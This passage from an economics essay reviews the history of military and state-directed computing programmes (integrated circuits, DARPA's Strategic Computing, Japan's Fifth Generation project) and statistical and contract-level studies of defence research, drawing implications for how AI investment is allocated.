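During the 1950s each US armed service funded its own way of shrinking electronics, but none of these programmes produced the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one chip. The Navy spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, which automated circuit assembly. It worked, but better ways of making transistors had overtaken it by the time it finished in 1953. The Army spent $26 million on "micromodules", and the Air Force backed an approach it called molecular electronics. Jack Kilby demonstrated the first integrated circuit at Texas Instruments in 1958 without government funding, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out how to manufacture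 it the following year.

Military officials had backed the wrong designs, but firms could see from their spending that the military would be a big customer. Texas Instruments apparently had only the military market in mind when Kilby developed the integrated circuit. This is close to what Acemoglu's model predicts when a buyer badly wants something and will pay for it.

Private buyers were much less keen. IBM, the largest private customer of the main semiconductor firms in 1960, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA, the civilian US space agency, chose them for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. Apollo needed 200,000 circuits, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user, according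 to another page from the museum.

Slomovic's figures for the first seven years of integrated circuit sales divide between buyers like this:

| Year | Bought by the US government ($ million) | Bought by everyone else ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
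| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Other customers' purchases overtook the government's in 1967. Government purchases were still growing, but sales to other customers rose from about $1 million in 1963 to $197 million in 1968. Since the government figures include NASA and other civilian agencies, the military share must have dropped below half sooner. For semiconductors of all kinds, the government's share peaked at 48% in 1960 and fell to 6% by 1973.

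Early government orders helped civilian buyers fairly directly. In the mid and late 1950s the military paid about twice the private price for semiconductor devices, which made the business worth entering. Large orders then let firms learn to make chips more cheaply. The Pentagon also wanted a second supplier for each part, which spread know-how between companies. Noyce wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million of government money had grown into about $100 million of research spending, much of it by companies. That would be large-scale crowding in, but Noyce was a vice president of a firm that sold to the government, and some of the $100 million might have been spent anyway.

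Kreps (2026), in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, describes the chip as part of a recurring American pattern in which government helps underwrite new technology. This is fair if "underwrite" mostly means "buy". The chip was invented without public money, so it would probably have been invented without the Air Force's research programmes. Mass production would probably have come later without Apollo and Minuteman, because the biggest private customer had just turned the chip down, though how much later is unknown.

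The armed forces lost their advantage as chip makers turned to computers, calculators and cars. The military needed chips that could survive radiation and extreme temperatures, and suppliers that would keep making them for the whole life of a weapon. It could use a shrinking share of commercial chips, and by the late 1970s the electronics in American weapons were falling further behind the state of the art. The Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme, which ran from 1980 to 1990 according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025).

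The programme's expected cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. All six contractors in its first main phase delivered working chips, most of them some months late. But in 1988 only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was being refitted with them, because weapons programme managers did not want to risk using new and expensive parts. The crossover model in the previous section assumed a half-year lag for technology that the state develops for itself. Here the lag lasted years, even though the military had specified the product.

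The Pentagon restricted commercial use of the new chips because it feared the Soviet Union would copy them. This annoyed contractors who had invested about $300 million of their own money. Intel had refused to take part, and by 1988 it was preparing to launch a commercial chip with more than a million transistors.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing programme in 1983. It was the closest the United States came in the twentieth century to a centrally planned push for AI. DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. The agency spent just over $1 billion over ten years, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002).

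DARPA wanted computers that could see, understand speech and reason. It planned to develop chips, computer designs and AI software together, and to prove them in three military applications. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, matches each application with its intended customer: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy. DARPA chose the applications itself and hoped the services would support them. Its plan lists involving all three services among its reasons for the choice, and the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes DARPA staff looking for applications that would intrigue the services.

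The programme's leaders disagreed about what they were building. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, wanted to develop general technology and follow the research wherever it led. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, needed products he could describe to Congress and the armed services. They never resolved this, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on it, none of which lasted long.

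The results were better for hardware than for AI. DARPA money helped establish massively parallel computers, in which many processors work on a problem at once. The main AI software of the period was the *expert system*, a program that applies rules gathered from human specialists. Some expert systems built for particular jobs went into military use and commercial products, but nobody built the general-purpose version that DARPA had promised. The programme ended in June 1993 without achieving machine intelligence, and according to Roland and Shiman, almost nobody noticed.

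DARPA officials dropped the programme's weaker parts and moved the stronger ones into a new programme for high-performance computing, whereas Kornai's account of soft budgets might lead one to expect them simply to keep funding failing work. They were less good at maintaining competition. In May 1993 congressional auditors criticised DARPA for emphasising hardware when the software was still too primitive to make parallel machines useful, and for making no major purchases from rivals of its two favoured suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines. Those two held about two-thirds of the market, but Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

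DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, later withdrew its funding, and never gave them all the records they asked for. They relied partly on papers that former employees had kept in garages and attics. Their verdict on the AI work is hardly in doubt, but the benefits of the hardware are harder to judge. Today's AI runs on parallel processors, but the chips that made parallel computing cheap came largely from the video game market. DARPA may have sped up by some years a development that would have happened without it.

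### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Strategic Computing was partly a reaction to Japan, whose Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had launched a ten-year project in 1982 to build a "fifth generation" of computers for AI. Roland and Shiman write that many in Congress found the project more alarming than the Soviet Union. Because it was civilian, it makes a useful comparison. If it had done much better than Strategic Computing, one might blame the military aim for the American disappointment.

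A committee of researchers, officials and industry specialists chose the goals of the Fifth Generation project after well over a hundred meetings. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account of them by Koichi Furukawa, a computer scientist at Keio University. The committee wanted a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. An inference is one step of reasoning, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because all men are. The researchers would write the software in a form of logic and design the machine around it.

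MITI paid the whole research budget of the Fifth Generation project, which had no particular customer for its machine. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, which is about two-fifths of what DARPA spent. The staff consisted of around 100 young engineers.

The project built much of what it had specified. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, by ICOT, the institute that ran it, lists parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system, a programming language and trial applications in legal reasoning and genetics. Some problems ran hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. Furukawa's forecasts imply that each board in the final machines performed roughly 200,000 inferences per second. A thousand boards working together perfectly would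 have reached 200 million per second, which is within the target range but far below the top of it.

The institute gave away its software, but hardly anyone outside could use it because the larger programs needed the institute's special machines, which few people owned. MITI therefore paid for two more years of work, starting in 1993, to convert the software to run on ordinary computers. The researchers wanted to share their software, whereas a military programme might have kept it secret.

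Opinions of the project depended on what people thought it was for. In 1992 the New York Times described it as fizzling out (story reproduced by San José State University). Its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics who had once called it reckless now complained that it had "failed to achieve such grand goals". Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called it an outstanding success, though he had been in touch with its leaders since 1979 and shared their faith in logic. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that commercial competitiveness was never the goal. Furukawa's account supports them, describing a deliberate shift from catching up with foreign industry to contributing to world science. Even by that standard, though, the project's success was limited, because logic programming, its central bet, did not become the basis of later AI.

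The civilian and military programmes had different customers and budgets but similar results, most likely because both relied heavily on reasoning from hand-written rules, which turned out to be a poor route to general intelligence. Private investors made the same mistake, and many companies selling expert systems and specialised AI computers failed from the late 1980s onwards. Neural networks, the approach behind today's systems, attracted some interest within Strategic Computing before fading there. Nelson's argument for backing many competing ideas applies here, but private investors in this period did not back enough of them either.

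### Soviet computing

The Soviet state directed computing for decades, with no commercial industry alongside it. Soviet engineers designed their own capable machines, notably Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6 of the 1960s. In the late 1960s the government decided to concentrate on a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Production began in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor.

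The Soviet decision to build IBM-compatible computers had a sensible motive, because the machines could run the large stock of software written for IBM's. It also meant that the main line of computers in a planned economy would follow choices an American company had made years earlier for its own customers in a commercial market.

Factors other than military direction may also explain why Soviet computing fell behind. Soviet factories struggled to make reliable components of many kinds, Western export controls kept out equipment, and the whole economy was planned, not just the part that served the armed forces. Defence budgets were secret, so researchers cannot compare spending with results as they can for Japan. Some Soviet research spending did have lasting local benefits, even though the country's computers fell behind. Gross and Sampat cite a 2022 study by Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia,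 which found that the "Science Cities" the Soviet government built for research in key technologies now have higher incomes, more skilled jobs and more patents.

### What case histories can show

People remember successes such as radar better than failures such as Project Tinkertoy, so famous cases can show that a method of allocating investment can work, but not how often it does. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA's directors don't mention Strategic Computing when they list the agency's successes for Congress, so anyone who judged DARPA by those lists would overrate it. The same bias affects market allocation, since Intel has had many more biographers than the chip companies that went bankrupt.

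The cases are not independent of each other either. Japan's plan helped to win funding for the American one, and both drew on the same ideas about AI, which were fashionable in computer science at the time. Their failures are therefore not two separate pieces of evidence against state direction.

The effect of wartime urgency is harder to account for. OSRD had the attention of the armed forces and of many of the country's best scientists because the country was at war. Gross and Sampat argue in a companion article that research in a crisis has different objectives from ordinary research, so the Nelson–Arrow argument alone isn't enough to decide how to organise it. The chip programme of the 1980s, Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation project were state programmes run in peacetime. All had competent staff and hundreds of millions of dollars, but none came close to OSRD's record of getting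 new technology into use. This suggests that urgency accounted for a good part of OSRD's success, but doesn't prove it, because radar in 1940 may have been an easier problem than AI in 1983.

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, is the most famous of these cases but the least useful guide for AI. It grew out of uranium research that Bush's committee had supported at Chicago, Berkeley and Columbia. Physicists had known roughly what they were trying to do since the discovery of fission in 1938, and they understood in theory how a chain reaction would release the energy. The engineering was very difficult, but a test would show whether they had succeeded. No company was developing atomic bombs commercially, so the government could hire the leading physicists without slowing private progress, and there was no better product it could have bought instead. Proposals to repeat the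 project for AI lack both advantages, because researchers do not agree on what the finished system would be, and private laboratories already employ the people and use the computers it would need.

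## Statistical studies: defence research, private research and productivity

Statistical studies partly avoid the bias towards famous cases because they use decades of budgets, including money that led to nothing. Two recent studies appear to disagree about defence research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) finds that when changes in defence budgets lead governments to fund more research, firms also spend more of their own money on research and productivity rises. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, revised December 2025) finds very high returns to civilian research funded by the US government, but no reliable sign of a lasting gain from defence research. Both studies count development (turning knowledge into products) as part of research, as official statistics do.

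### Defence budgets and private research

Governments choose whom to fund, which makes it hard to tell whether public money leads firms to do more research. If governments help industries in trouble, public funding will coincide with falling private research and seem to reduce it, even when it has the opposite effect. If they back industries that are already thriving, the funding will seem to increase private research more than it does.

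Moretti and colleagues deal with this by using an *instrument*, something that changes public funding for reasons unrelated to how an industry is doing. Defence research budgets rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks. In the United States they grew under President Reagan, shrank after the Cold War and grew again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such an increase brings a lot of money to aerospace and very little to textiles. For each industry, one can therefore predict

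defence research funding = expected share of the industry × the country's total defence research that year.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019, working paper revised August 2020) calculate the expected share from the previous year's shares in the United States and France, not from the country's own budget. They weight the American and French shares by how closely the country's patents resemble those of each. If German officials moved defence money towards a struggling German chemical industry, the expected share for German chemicals would stay the same. The economists then use only the part of public funding that moves with the expected share.

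Their main data cover 26 industries in 26 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, from 1987 to 2009. They estimate

ln(private research in year t) = α · ln(government-funded research in year t − 1) + controls + error.

The controls remove permanent differences between industries in each country, worldwide changes in each industry, and each country's trend. The coefficient α is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in private research for each 1% change in public funding. The preferred estimate is 0.518, so a 10% increase in public funding raises private research the following year by about 5%. The published article gives the effect as 5% to 6%, a range that comes from different versions of the estimate. This understates the uncertainty, because the standard error of 0.204 implies a 95% confidence interval from about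 0.12 to 0.92. Crowding in is therefore well supported, but a 10% increase in public funding could plausibly raise private research by anywhere from 1% to 9%.

Public money might have this effect for several reasons. A laboratory built for a military contract, and what scientists learn there, can also serve commercial projects. Public money may help firms that can't borrow for risky research, and other firms in the industry may learn from the results.

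The second dataset follows 12,539 French firms between 1980 and 2015 and compares each firm with itself in different years. Among these firms, 10% more public funding brings only about 1.2% more private research, and the estimate is of borderline statistical significance. For French industries as a whole, the increase is about 3.5%. The effect on an industry should be larger if rivals respond to what a funded firm discovers, but the French estimates for defence subsidies alone are smaller for industries than for firms.

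A war brings orders as well as defence research. After September 2001, American aircraft makers could expect to sell more military planes, and might have done more research for that reason alone, as Acemoglu's model predicts. Moretti and colleagues tested this by replacing defence research with other military spending, such as equipment purchases and pay. This other spending had no measurable relationship with private research, which suggests that orders did not explain the result, although the economists accept that they can't completely rule this out.

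Goolsbee's objection about scientists' pay is harder to dismiss. In the simple comparisons across OECD countries, the number of research workers rose considerably more than their pay, but the instrumental-variable estimates are too imprecise to confirm this. Some of the additional researchers may also have come from other industries, and a study of this design doesn't subtract what those industries lost.

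### From an elasticity to dollars

People often misread elasticities as amounts of money. For example, according to the headline of *Fact of the Week* (2021), from the Washington think tank ITIF, every dollar of US defence research leads to another 52 cents of private research. The 52 cents appears to be the elasticity of 0.52 restated as money.

The correct conversion also needs the amounts that firms and the government already spend:

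extra private dollars per public dollar = α × (private research ÷ public research).

In 2002, US aerospace manufacturers did $4,306 million of research with government money and $5,349 million with private money. A 10% increase in the government-funded part would have been $431 million. With an elasticity of 0.518, privately funded research would have risen by 5.18%, or $277 million, which is 64 cents for each extra public dollar. ITIF's figure of 52 cents would be right only in an industry where the government and firms spent the same amount.

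The conversion is reliable only for small changes. Moretti and colleagues estimate that without defence funding, which made up 70% of the public total, private aerospace research would have been 36% lower, a loss of $1.948 billion. They got the 36% by multiplying 70% by 0.518, but their equation is in logarithms, and solving it exactly gives a drop of 47%, or about $2.5 billion. Neither figure is very reliable, because the data can't show what happens when an industry loses such a large part of its funding.

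The formula gives stranger results where private spending is much larger than public spending. If firms spend ten times as much as the government, it implies that each public dollar brings in $5.18 of private money. The four largest American AI investors plan about $730 billion of capital spending, and the Pentagon's 2027 request includes $27.3 billion for military AI and autonomy that doesn't depend on a separate bill. If capital spending is treated as research, which it isn't, the formula implies that each Pentagon dollar would bring in about $14 of private money. This is hard to believe, and it suggests that the elasticity varies with the mix of public and private spending. The 0.518 estimate is therefore unsuitable for forecasting how a larger military AI budget would affect private investment.

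### Productivity at home and abroad

Moretti and colleagues report small productivity gains from defence research. Raising it by one percentage point of an industry's value added would lift annual productivity growth from 0.98% to 1.06%. That would roughly triple US defence research, which averaged about 0.5% of value added. After September 2001, it rose by a more realistic amount, from 0.45% to 0.60% of US output. They estimate that this raised annual productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points, which would make the economy 0.1% more productive after 20 years. They call the effect "significant but not overwhelming", and even that seems generous for the United States. However, the estimate covers only gains within the same industry over a short period, so it may miss a good part of the benefit. The French data couldn't provide a check, because the instrument was too weak there to estimate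 productivity effects.

Government-funded research in one country also raises private research in the same industry abroad. The estimated size of this effect depends on which countries count as close to each other. Grouping countries by similar income per person gives an elasticity of 0.15, and grouping them by similarity in the technologies they patent gives 0.91. Grouping them by the share of people with higher education gives no clear effect. Privately funded research either has no effect on foreign firms' research or reduces it, perhaps because those firms give up on a race they expect to lose.

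Moretti and colleagues suggest that governments may require recipients to publish, or that publicly funded research may be more basic. Neither explanation fits defence research very well, since much of it is secret and most of it is development.

Research also raises productivity abroad, but the estimates can't show who gains more. In one version of the equation that includes both foreign and domestic research, the estimated domestic effect falls almost to zero. Research spending at home and abroad tends to rise and fall together, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

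So a government that pays for defence research probably also helps firms in other countries. But most of the countries in the data are American allies or friendly to the United States, and neither China nor Russia belongs to the OECD. The estimates therefore don't show how much a rival would benefit if the government withheld its results from that country.

### Seventy years of American research budgets

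Fieldhouse and Mertens study the whole US economy instead of separate industries. They collected figures on the research money that Congress approved each year from 1947 to 2019 for the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They identified 257 large changes in this funding and read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find the reason for each one.

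They excluded 46 changes made in response to the state of the economy, such as additional medical research funding in the 2009 stimulus package, because a recovery from recession could otherwise look like a result of the research. They kept changes with long-term aims, such as building missile submarines or landing on the Moon. They tracked productivity for 15 years after each change, controlling for earlier trends in productivity, private research, share prices and expected military spending.

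Productivity changes little for several years after an increase in civilian research, then climbs slowly. An increase that raises the government's total stock of research by 1% leaves productivity about 0.2% higher after 15 years. Part of this gain comes from roads, schools and other infrastructure that states and cities build in the meantime. Without that part, the gain is about 0.11%.

Dividing the elasticity of 0.11 by the size of the research stock, which is about 6% of national output, gives a rate of return of roughly 180%. Estimating the return directly gives 171%, and the reliable estimates lie between 140% and 210%. An additional $1 of civilian research stock therefore adds between $1.40 and $2.10 to output each year, although the stock loses about 16% of its value annually and needs replacing. As expected, the number of researchers rises first, followed by valuable patents and new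 doctorates in science and engineering, and then productivity.

These returns are far above those on most investments, which is a reason for caution. The estimates depend heavily on the space race, when research budgets changed most. Without NASA's budget changes, the estimated return is still about 160%, but the 95% confidence interval then runs from 62% to 401%. Leaving out the late 1950s and early 1960s makes the result only marginally significant. It seems safe to conclude that civilian research paid off very well on average, but it is much less clear that another dollar spent today would earn 171%.

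### The estimates for defence research

The table shows how much productivity changes when the government's research stock grows by 1%, with all the growth coming from either civilian or defence research. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Budget changes used in the estimate | Civilian research | Defence research |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian only, total research stock | 0.11 (0.09 to 0.15) | – |
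| Defence only, total research stock | – | −0.13 (−1.20 to 0.04) |
| Civilian only, separate stocks | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.19) | −0.01 (−0.22 to 0.39) |
| Civilian and defence, separate stocks | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.19) | −0.07 (−0.27 to 0.40) |
| Civilian without NASA, separate stocks | 0.11 (−2.00 to 0.58) | 0.20 (−2.00 to 0.69) |

The −2.00 in the last row is the lowest value that Fieldhouse and Mertens tested, so the true lower limits could be lower. The estimate in the second row is also less reliable than it looks, because civilian research tends to rise after a defence increase and the estimate doesn't separate the two.

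None of the defence estimates differs reliably from zero. But an interval from −0.22 to 0.39 includes 0.10, the estimate for civilian research, so defence research might raise productivity just as much, or it might reduce it. According to the paper, no firm conclusions can be drawn about "the size—or even the sign" of the effect.

In the main version of the analysis, productivity is significantly higher between two and eight years after an increase in defence research. It later drops below where it would have been without the increase, though this drop is generally not statistically significant. With fewer controls, the effect is not significant at any point.

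Fieldhouse and Mertens also calculate that government research accounts for about one-fifth of the growth in US business productivity since the Second World War, assuming that defence research contributed nothing. This assumption is compatible with their estimates, but they haven't shown it to be true, and they consider it plausible that wartime defence research helped productivity in the 1950s.

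### Why both results can hold

The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. Fieldhouse and Mertens also find that private research rises after a defence increase. For each dollar added to the stock of defence research, the private stock is up to 85 cents higher after about five years, compared with at most 20 cents after a civilian increase. Unlike Moretti and colleagues, they also find a later reversal, in which the private stock falls to as much as 88 cents below where it would have been. Moretti and colleagues relate private research to public funding one year earlier, so their main estimate captures the early rise and is not designed to detect a reversal a decade later. Defence research budgets tend to fall after a build-up, and firms may cut their own research when the contracts end.

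The productivity results differ less than they seem, because the effect that Moretti and colleagues estimate is too small to detect in the American data. If the increase in defence research after September 2001 had lasted 15 years and added 0.005 percentage points to productivity growth each year, productivity would have ended up about 0.075% higher. Defence makes up around two-fifths of the government's research stock, so a one-third increase in defence research would eventually raise the total stock by about 13%. Dividing 0.075 by 13 gives an elasticity of roughly 0.006. The margins of error on the defence estimates in the table are dozens of times larger.

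The type of research probably matters as well. When civilian research spending rises by a dollar at its peak, up to 32 cents goes to basic research and up to 20 cents to applied research. When defence research spending rises by a dollar, up to 66 cents goes to development. Other firms learn less from tests of a particular missile than from a discovery about materials. These figures understate the share of defence money that goes to late-stage work, because US statisticians mostly count the Pentagon's spending on "operational systems development" as equipment rather than research.

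Fieldhouse and Mertens' other explanation is secrecy. Civilian agencies run programmes to pass their findings on to companies, while the armed forces often have to keep theirs from spreading. Chakraborty's growth model assumes this loss from secrecy. The explanation is plausible but untested here, since neither study compares secret with open defence research. If secrecy only delays the benefits, 15 years may be too short to see them.

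The choice of countries explains less of the difference between the two studies. Fieldhouse and Mertens use only American data, but Moretti and colleagues get an elasticity of 0.56 when they leave the United States out, close to their main estimate, so crowding in doesn't depend on anything specific to the Pentagon. Whether the later reversal also happens in other countries is unknown.

Other work from 2025 doesn't settle the question. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico find that increases in military spending raise productivity in the long run, and attribute this to a larger share of government spending going to research. This counts somewhat in favour of defence research, but their study doesn't separate it from civilian research. Andrea Gazzani and colleagues compare publicly funded patents by agency and find that work funded by the National Institutes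 of Health and the National Science Foundation benefits other innovators most, followed by work funded by the Department of Energy and NASA. That ranking fits the idea that basic, open research spreads furthest.

A government that wanted economic growth would therefore do better to spend its next research dollar on civilian science than on defence. Defence research may also raise growth, but its return is very uncertain, whereas the return on civilian research is probably high.

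### Applying the results to AI

Both studies measure economic gain, which isn't why armies fund research. An aircraft that radar can't detect may win or prevent a war without making any factory more efficient. The research behind it would look like a waste in these statistics, while research that improved airliners but failed to produce a usable weapon would look like a success. The estimates don't measure the adoption lag or how capable an army becomes.

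The studies also compare more public research with less, in economies where private firms carry on with their own, rather than military direction with market allocation. The closest to that comparison is a rough calculation by Moretti and colleagues about US tax credits, which subsidise research but let firms choose the projects. They estimate that $11.3 billion of credits raises total research by $14.2 billion, and that the same money spent on direct grants would raise it by $30.7 billion. They stress how uncertain this is. The calculation also depends on the elasticity that gave implausible results for AI, and it covers how much research gets done, not whether officials choose better projects than firms do.

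Rates of return offer another indirect comparison between private and public research. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite an estimate that private research in the United States returns 55% a year to society, well below their figure for civilian public research. This gap supports the Nelson–Arrow argument that markets leave valuable research undone. It doesn't show that the state would do better by taking over the research that firms already do, because the public projects with the highest returns may be the ones that firms had no reason to start.

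Most of the evidence is also older than modern AI. The OECD data end in 2009, the French data in 2015 and the American data in 2021, before ChatGPT. The largest budget changes date from the Cold War, when private research was much smaller. The stock of business research in the United States was worth about 1% of national output just after the Second World War and almost 15% in recent years. Public money in the 1950s could pay for laboratories that no company would have built. Publicly funded AI projects today would more often compete with companies for the same chips and researchers, so crowding in would probably be weaker than these studies found, unless the state paid for work that firms were neglecting.

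Averages over decades also combine very different kinds of contract. *Making defence spending pay*, a podcast episode about Van Reenen's research, describes a US Air Force programme in which competitions that let firms propose what to build brought in more start-ups and original patents than those that specified the product.

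## Contract-level studies: the US Air Force and Chinese police procurement

The Air Force programme that Van Reenen studied is the closest thing to an experiment on how armed forces should buy new technology. From 2018 the service ran two kinds of competition for small firms side by side. One specified the product, and the other let firms propose anything they thought the Air Force could use. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024; published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2025) compared firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, so the team was not entirely independent of the service whose reform it was judging.

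### Two kinds of competition

Both competitions belong to Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme that Congress created in 1982 to pay small firms for research. Firms use a first-phase award to study whether an idea is feasible. They can then apply for a second-phase award of $300,000 to $2 million to build a prototype.

The specified competitions can be very narrow. One was for an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. The open competitions set no topic and encourage firms to adapt something they are already developing for civilian customers. An open first-phase award paid about $50,000 for three months' work, and a specified one paid $150,000 for nine months.

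Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge applies both to specifying a technology and to holding an open competition. Officials can't specify a technology they have never heard of. Firms may know little about what a maintenance crew or a drone pilot needs, so an open competition may attract many proposals that nobody in the Air Force wants.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Firms that win awards are probably better than firms that lose, so a simple comparison would attribute the effects of their quality to the award. Howell and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing firms just above and just below the Air Force's cutoff for winning. Evaluators score each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects, and the budget determines how many of the top scorers win, so the last firm to win and the first to lose are much alike. About 81% of applicants had at least one of their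 three scores on the opposite side of the cutoff from their overall result, which made it hard for any single evaluator to manipulate the result.

The main sample consists of 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. For each outcome, the economists estimated

outcome = β₁ · won + β₂ · (won × open) + distance from the cutoff + competition effect + error,

giving more weight to firms near the cutoff. β₁ is the effect of winning a specified award, and β₁ + β₂ is the effect of winning an open one. The table gives both in percentage points, for outcomes up to January 2023.

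| Outcome | Share of all applicants | Effect of an open award | Effect of a specified award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | +11.4 | −8.6 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | +11.8 | −0.6 |
| Patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | 3.6% | +7.0 | −1.4 |
| More than one later SBIR award | 3.1% | −0.7 | +9.3 |

An open award raised a firm's chances of a later military contract, of venture funding and of a patent. A specified award seems to have raised only the chance of winning more specified awards, and even that result misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Specified awards had no positive effect on the other outcomes before 2018, when the open competitions began, so their weak results are not simply due to open competitions drawing away the good projects.

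The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The significance level that Howell and colleagues report for the 11.4 points implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 21. For specified awards, the interval for military contracts runs from about −24 to +7, so the data from these firms alone can't rule out a useful gain. A larger sample of 21,365 proposals going back to 2003 nearly rules one out, with an interval from about −4.5 to +0.5. The open award's effect on military contracts is smaller in that sample, at 7.4 points.

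Another weakness is that all the open awards in the main sample came from six competitions, while the specified awards came from 328. With so few competitions, the usual margins of error can be too narrow. The economists therefore reshuffled wins and losses at random among firms within two places of the cutoff, to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. The results were about as statistically significant as before.

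Howell and colleagues think the $50,000 award had such a large effect because winners used it to prove their technology was useful to the military, then used that proof to win over investors and other military buyers. This explanation fits Acemoglu's model of how demand steers research. It also helps to explain why the advantage of open over specified awards in winning military contracts was larger among firms outside the aerospace and defence industry (16.4 points) than among all firms in the larger sample (9.4 points).

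The best-known winner is Anduril, whose first US government contract was an open award in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had at least $756 million in contracts from the Navy, the Air Force and Special Operations Command. But Anduril had venture capital funding and was building military products from the start, so it would probably have become a military contractor without the open award.

### Better firms or better rules

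The open competitions attracted different firms from the specified ones. Nearly 10% of open applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with about 2% of specified applicants, and more of them were based near San Francisco, Boston or New York. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers controls for such differences within each competition, but awards in open competitions might still have had more effect because a small award does more for a well-connected start-up than for a research firm outside those cities. If so, the Air Force could have got the same result by inviting start-ups to its specified competitions.

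In one of several tests, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before entering an open one. Winning an open award raised these firms' chance of a later military contract by 16.4 percentage points, so this effect doesn't depend on newcomers. The effect on venture capital was about half as large as in the main sample and no longer reliable.

They also compared specified competitions with each other, using software to measure how much the proposals in each one varied. Winning raised the chance of a patent by about 4 percentage points in competitions loose enough to attract varied proposals, but lowered it by 3.4 points in tighter ones. This is the most direct evidence that specifying the product does harm, because all these awards came from the same programme under the same rules. The evidence is weaker for military use than for invention, because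 the difference in military contracts was less reliable and stopped being significant once they controlled for firms' age, size and technology.

An earlier study by Howell found large benefits from SBIR awards at the US Department of Energy, so government grants as such were not the problem. The department's calls cover whole fields, such as solar hardware and software. It also gives a smaller share of its awards to repeat winners, which may account for part of the difference.

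### Limits of the Air Force evidence

The state paid for both kinds of award and chose the winners, so this is mainly a comparison of two ways for a government to buy. The closest thing to market allocation is the firms that narrowly lost, which had to carry on without the award. Only winners of open awards did better than the firms that narrowly lost the same kind of award. Some of the winners' gains may have come at the losers' expense, however, because the Pentagon and venture capitalists both have limited budgets. If a winner took a contract that a loser would otherwise have got, the measured effect would be larger than the benefit to the Air Force.

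Howell and colleagues count any military contract outside SBIR worth more than $50,000 as technology adoption, even if it doesn't involve the technology in the original proposal. Aevum, a rocket company, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract two months later, which is very fast if the award led to the contract. Signing a contract also comes before soldiers use the product, so the study doesn't measure the adoption lag.

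The firms were small, with about 20 employees on average, and no SBIR project is classified. An air force can't buy a stealth bomber through an open call for ideas, because somebody has to decide how thousands of parts fit together. Howell and colleagues suggest that open competitions suit technology that is modular and has many civilian uses. Much military software fits that description, so the results are more relevant to AI than to bombers or submarines.

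### What happened to the open competitions

Congress required open competitions across the programme in 2022, and in the Air Force they have largely replaced specified ones, according to the National Academies' *DOD's SBIR/STTR Processes* (2026). GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that 43% of open winners had never held a federal contract, compared with 14% of specified winners, and that the Air Force issued open awards 108 to 126 days faster on average. This saving of about four months is useful if the contracting process accounts for much of the adoption lag.

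Smaller defence agencies had more trouble with open calls. Some told the National Academies that they received more proposals than they could evaluate, and that many had nothing to do with their needs. A project that no military unit asked for may also have no unit willing to pay for the next stage. DARPA and others therefore narrowed their open calls. Open calls seem to work best for a buyer like the Air Force, which is large enough to evaluate many proposals and find a use for unexpected ideas. But some small buyers also did well. The military's chemical and biological defence office attracted a wider range of firms without receiving more proposals than it could handle, and held two open competitions in 2024.

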